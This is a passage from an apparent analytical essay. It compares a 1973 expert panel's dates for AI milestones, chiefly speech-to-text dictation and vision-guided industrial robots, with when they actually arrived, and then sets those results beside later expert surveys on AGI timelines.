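Doubters also complained that optimists avoided dates. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The 1973 study did give dates for the milestones it forecast.

### Near dates and distant ones

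The panel's forecasts look boldest for the robot tutor and the universal game player, supposedly narrow products that would need many of the abilities of an intelligent adult. The panel expected prototypes of both within about ten years, while the median respondent in the Michie poll expected adult-level intelligence to take 50 years. The two views are compatible only if programmers could separate teaching and learning from the rest of human intelligence, or if the panel had simpler machines in mind than the definitions described.

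The authors warned that people overestimate the near future and underestimate the longer term. If that is right, the dates for products, all within about 12 years, were probably too early, and the Michie poll's date for human-level intelligence was probably too late.

Shannon had offered a reason for the second half of this pattern. He wrote that prophecies are usually too conservative because people tend to extend the recent past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. The first half could come from the mistake of treating a successful demonstration as most of the way to a working product. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, researchers were finding that methods that worked in simple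 demonstrations often failed on larger problems. Muehlhauser dates the peak of excitement about AI to 1956 through 1973, so the panel gave its answers just before the excitement faded.

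## How the dates compare with what happened

The panel's dates for the talking typewriter and the industrial robot, the two products with the clearest evidence, were close to right for limited early machines but much too early for machines that met the whole definition. The delay ratio measures this error as the number of years from 1973 until a product arrived, divided by the number the panel forecast. A ratio of 2 means the product took twice as long as forecast.

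Each product needs two arrival dates, one for the first system that met a loose reading of the definition and one for the first that met it in full. Rounded forecasts also have to be converted to single years, such as 1985 for "the mid-1980s", 1980 for "about 1980" and 1978 for "the late 1970s". Short forecasts are the most sensitive to these choices. Moving a product's arrival by one year changes the ratio by 0.2 if the panel expected it in five years, but by less than 0.1 for the typewriter.

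### The talking typewriter

The panel expected a prototype in 1985, 12 years after the study. For a system that arrived in year Y:

delay ratio = (Y − 1973) / 12

IBM had a machine in 1985, the forecast year, that fits a loose reading of the forecast, giving a ratio of (1985 − 1973) / 12, or 1.0. *The development of an experimental discrete dictation recognizer* (Jelinek, 1985) described it as a prototype for dictating office memos, which worked in real time and had a 5,000-word vocabulary. But users had to say each word separately, and the forecast was for a typewriter that could keep up with normal speech.

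IBM soon expanded the vocabulary to 20,000 words. Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues (1987), in *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, reported average error rates of 2.9% for the machine with the smaller vocabulary and 5.4% for the 20,000-word machine. The test conditions were favorable. All seven speakers belonged to the research group, each user first read a training script to the machine for about 20 minutes, and the test sentences contained only words in the machine's vocabulary. When the smaller-vocabulary machine transcribed the 20,000-word machine's test sentences, its error rate rose to 10.2%. Judging by the timings, the speakers also said only about one word per second.

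Software for recognizing continuous speech went on sale in 1997, 12 years after the forecast date. Dragon Systems shipped NaturallySpeaking in June and IBM's ViaVoice followed in August, according to MIT Technology Review's *Enter the Dragon* (1998). The trade magazine article *Dictation Products Break Through With More on the Horizon* described Dragon's program as the first general-purpose, large-vocabulary product for continuous speech. The ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait is (1997 − 1973) / 12, or 2.0, if "the mid-1980s" means 1985. It would be 2.2 for 1984 or 1.8 for 1986.

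These programs could keep up with a speaker, but their accuracy was doubtful. Hershman (1997), in *Speak Naturally*, put dictation software's accuracy at around 95% once it had adapted to its user. At that rate, a 200-word letter would contain about ten mistakes.

Matching human accuracy took almost two more decades. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared a Microsoft system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. The system got 5.8% of words wrong in calls between strangers, against 5.9% for the professionals. In calls between friends and family, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%. If 2016 is taken as the arrival date, the milestone took 43 years against a forecast of 12, a ratio of 3.6.

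Some researchers thought the human benchmark was too easy. Microsoft had added the recordings to a transcription company's weekly workload without comment, so the error rates reflected ordinary professional work. On a similar test, very careful transcribers had error rates of only 4.1% to 4.5%. IBM researchers ran their own comparison and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that computers had not yet matched people on calls between strangers and were far from doing so on calls between friends and family.

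Microsoft's benchmark seems about right for scoring the 1973 forecast, because the definition referred to a human typist, not a team of careful checkers. Dictation is also easier to follow than a family telephone call. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) recounts that the developers of the Deep Speech 2 system had already claimed in 2015 to rival human transcribers on read English. That date would give a ratio of 3.5. If human-level accuracy came two years after Microsoft's announcement, the ratio would rise only to about 3.8.

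The accuracy of speech recognition still depends on the speaker. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) report in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* that the best systems on a popular benchmark have an error rate of about 4.4% overall and about 2% on read speech. But when they tested a leading open-source system on clear recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard British accents, errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most of the wrong words changed the meaning. The system also produced text for 57 of the 69 passages that the linguists could not make out.

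### The industrial robot

The panel expected prototypes of robots with eye–hand coordination in about 1980, so the ratio is (Y − 1973) / 7. On the loosest reading, the ratio would be zero because the product already existed. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) cited an October 1973 paper on General Motors' wheel-mounting system. But that paper's title calls the job "a simulated assembly task", so the system was still some way from factory work.

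A better candidate appeared on time, in February 1980. *A Vision–Controlled Robot for Part Transfer* (Holland, Rossol and colleagues, 1980) described a robot that picked up randomly placed parts from a moving conveyor belt. It could cope with the visual clutter of a factory, and operators could easily retrain it for new parts with complex curved shapes. This candidate's ratio is 7 / 7, or 1.0.

Factory use followed quickly. In *Vision system sorts castings at General Motors Canada*, Baumann and Wilmshurst (1982) reported the first production use of the company's Consight vision system, at a foundry in Ontario. Three robots sorted up to six kinds of castings at up to 1,400 an hour. A ratio of 1.3 is very good here, because the forecast was only about prototypes and this machine was in daily use.

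However, the foundry's robots sorted parts, while the panel's robot was supposed to inspect and assemble products in many kinds of factory. Such successes do not seem to have spread easily. Assembly Magazine later judged that vision-guided robots of the early 1980s worked only under laboratory-controlled conditions, although the foundry, a harsh environment, was an exception. The full version of the product almost certainly came after 1982, which would put its ratio above 1.3. Its arrival is hard to date because robots moved into different kinds of work gradually.

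| Product | System | What it achieved | Year | Years late | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking typewriter | IBM dictation prototype | Real-time dictation, one word at a time | 1985 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Talking typewriter | NaturallySpeaking | Continuous dictation, with more mistakes | 1997 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Talking typewriter | Microsoft research system | Accuracy of professional transcribers | 2016 | 31 | 3.6 |
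| Industrial robot | Conveyor-belt robot | Picking up randomly placed parts | 1980 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Industrial robot | Consight at the foundry | Sorting castings in production | 1982 | 2 | 1.3 |

### The other products

The other products are harder to score because their definitions are less specific. The definition of automatic identification specified voices, fingerprints or faces, so a hand-measuring device already on sale in 1974 probably shouldn't count, even on a loose reading. Counting it would give a ratio of 0.2. The full product has no clear arrival date, because the definition set no minimum number of people.

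Medical programs count somewhat in the panel's favour. Interactive diagnosis programs already existed by 1974, so on the loosest reading the ratio is at most 1/7, or about 0.1. The full version, which had to take data directly from patients, is harder to date because nobody specified how many illnesses it had to recognise or how often it could be wrong.

For the universal game player, Xiong and colleagues wrote in 2016 that machines had reached or surpassed human performance at chess and Go. The ratio for those two games is at most 43 / 7, or 6.1, and could be much lower. This doesn't show when a machine could learn an unfamiliar game from its owner, which was the hardest part of the definition.

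A ratio for the robot tutor or the artificial organs would depend mainly on what the scorer counted as success, such as whether a tutor could teach only one school subject or whether one working organ was enough.

No panel date is known for machine translation, but RAND's experts in 1964 had expected grammatically correct automatic translation between 1974 and 1979. Locke gave little reason to think they would be right in *Machine Translation* (1975), writing that a good technical translator needs knowledge of the subject even more than of the two languages, and that nobody had yet given a computer a specialist's knowledge of a technical field.

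### The unsolved problems

Firschein and colleagues listed unsolved problems alongside the dates, and these may explain some of the delays. The problems were in representation, perception, background knowledge in language, and deduction from large numbers of facts. Firschein and colleagues wrote that the field was "still far from any satisfactory solution" to the perception problems, but the panel expected typewriters and factory robots, which both depended on perception, within 12 years.

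If these problems caused the delays, the products that most depended on solving them should have been delayed most. The robot tutor and universal game player would be the best tests because they needed both good language understanding and flexible learning, but neither has a reliable ratio. Comparing different versions of the same product is more useful. IBM's 1985 prototype required speakers to pause between words, so it didn't have to divide continuous speech into words. The 1980 robot only had to find parts on a conveyor belt, not understand a whole workshop. Both arrived on time, while the versions that needed more general perception took longer.

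The list was more accurate about the difficulties than about the solutions. In the 1970s, many AI researchers thought a machine could recognise sentences only if it knew English grammar, who was speaking and what the speaker might want to say. According to MIT Technology Review, James and Janet Baker, who later founded Dragon Systems, wrote a simpler program that calculated how likely two or three words were to appear together and combined this with how well each word matched the sound. It had no knowledge of grammar or the world, but it soon outperformed its rivals.

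IBM's Tangora used similar statistics to choose between words that sound the same, so it could correctly transcribe "Twenty two people are too many to speak to" without understanding the sentence. Firschein and his co-authors were right that a computer needed more than the sounds, but word frequencies substituted well for much of the knowledge they had in mind.

The substitute was imperfect. Harrington and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a system transcribed "I had a bit of dessert" as "I had a bit of Giza", a mistake that a typist who understood the sentence would be unlikely to make.

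Slow computers also contributed to the delay. While working at IBM in the 1970s, the Bakers designed a program that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but it needed about an hour per sentence on a mainframe. If a sentence takes six seconds to say, the computer would have had to be 600 times faster to keep up. In late 1993 the Bakers worked out that desktop computers would be fast enough within a few years. This time the common forecast was too late, as others in the industry expected to wait at least five years and pundits were still saying 2000 or later in autumn 1995.

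### Prototypes and products

One could defend the panel's dates as forecasts of prototypes, which late commercial success does not refute. The study asked for prototype and commercial dates separately. This defense works well for the industrial robot, because a convincing prototype appeared in the forecast year, which would have been enough without the foundry's robots.

The distinction between a prototype and a finished product helps the typewriter forecast much less. Dragon set up the team for its continuous-speech product in 1994. Even if a working prototype had existed that year, the ratio would fall only from 2.0 to 1.75. The 2015 and 2016 systems were already research systems, so the distinction does not reduce their ratios. Companies were selling continuous dictation long before any laboratory demonstrated the accuracy that the panel's prototype was supposed to have.

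The panel might also have meant its dates as rougher estimates than they appear. If its members had been as uncertain as RAND's experts in 1964, they would have been 90% confident that a talking typewriter would exist by about 1995. NaturallySpeaking came out only two years after that, but speech recognition didn't reach human-level accuracy until about 20 years after it.

The workshop's forecast was about when dictation would be available, and its 15-year limit ended in 1988. Dragon started selling a general-purpose dictation program in 1990, but users had to pause between words. Continuous dictation became available in 1997, nine years after the limit.

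### The Michie poll's 50-year answer

The Michie poll's median date for adult human-level intelligence, 2022, has also passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026) still treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a future development. AGI here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fell in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years.

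An arrival in 2030, 58 years after the 1972 poll, would give a ratio of 58 / 50, or about 1.2. The largest recent expert survey cited in the RAND report had a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which would give 1.5. That may well be too high, because the survey dates from 2023 and its standard is stricter than the intelligence of one adult. Both ratios are closer to 1 than the 2.0 for the typewriter that takes continuous speech, although matching an adult's intelligence is a far more ambitious goal.

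The study's warning about long-term forecasts implied that the poll's median date would prove too late. On these estimates it was too early, though the poll's respondents did better than the panel in relative terms.

### Recent expert surveys

In more recent surveys, experts have tended to move their dates earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared a 2019 survey of 296 machine learning researchers with a survey from 2016. The date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and they also became more optimistic about AI assembling any LEGO set and composing a Top 40 song. Their forecast for human-level intelligence hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060. But between large surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047,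 and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. These revisions suggest that researchers had come to see their earlier dates as too late, whereas the panel's date for the typewriter was too early. They don't show that milestones have arrived early, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking its experts' accuracy.
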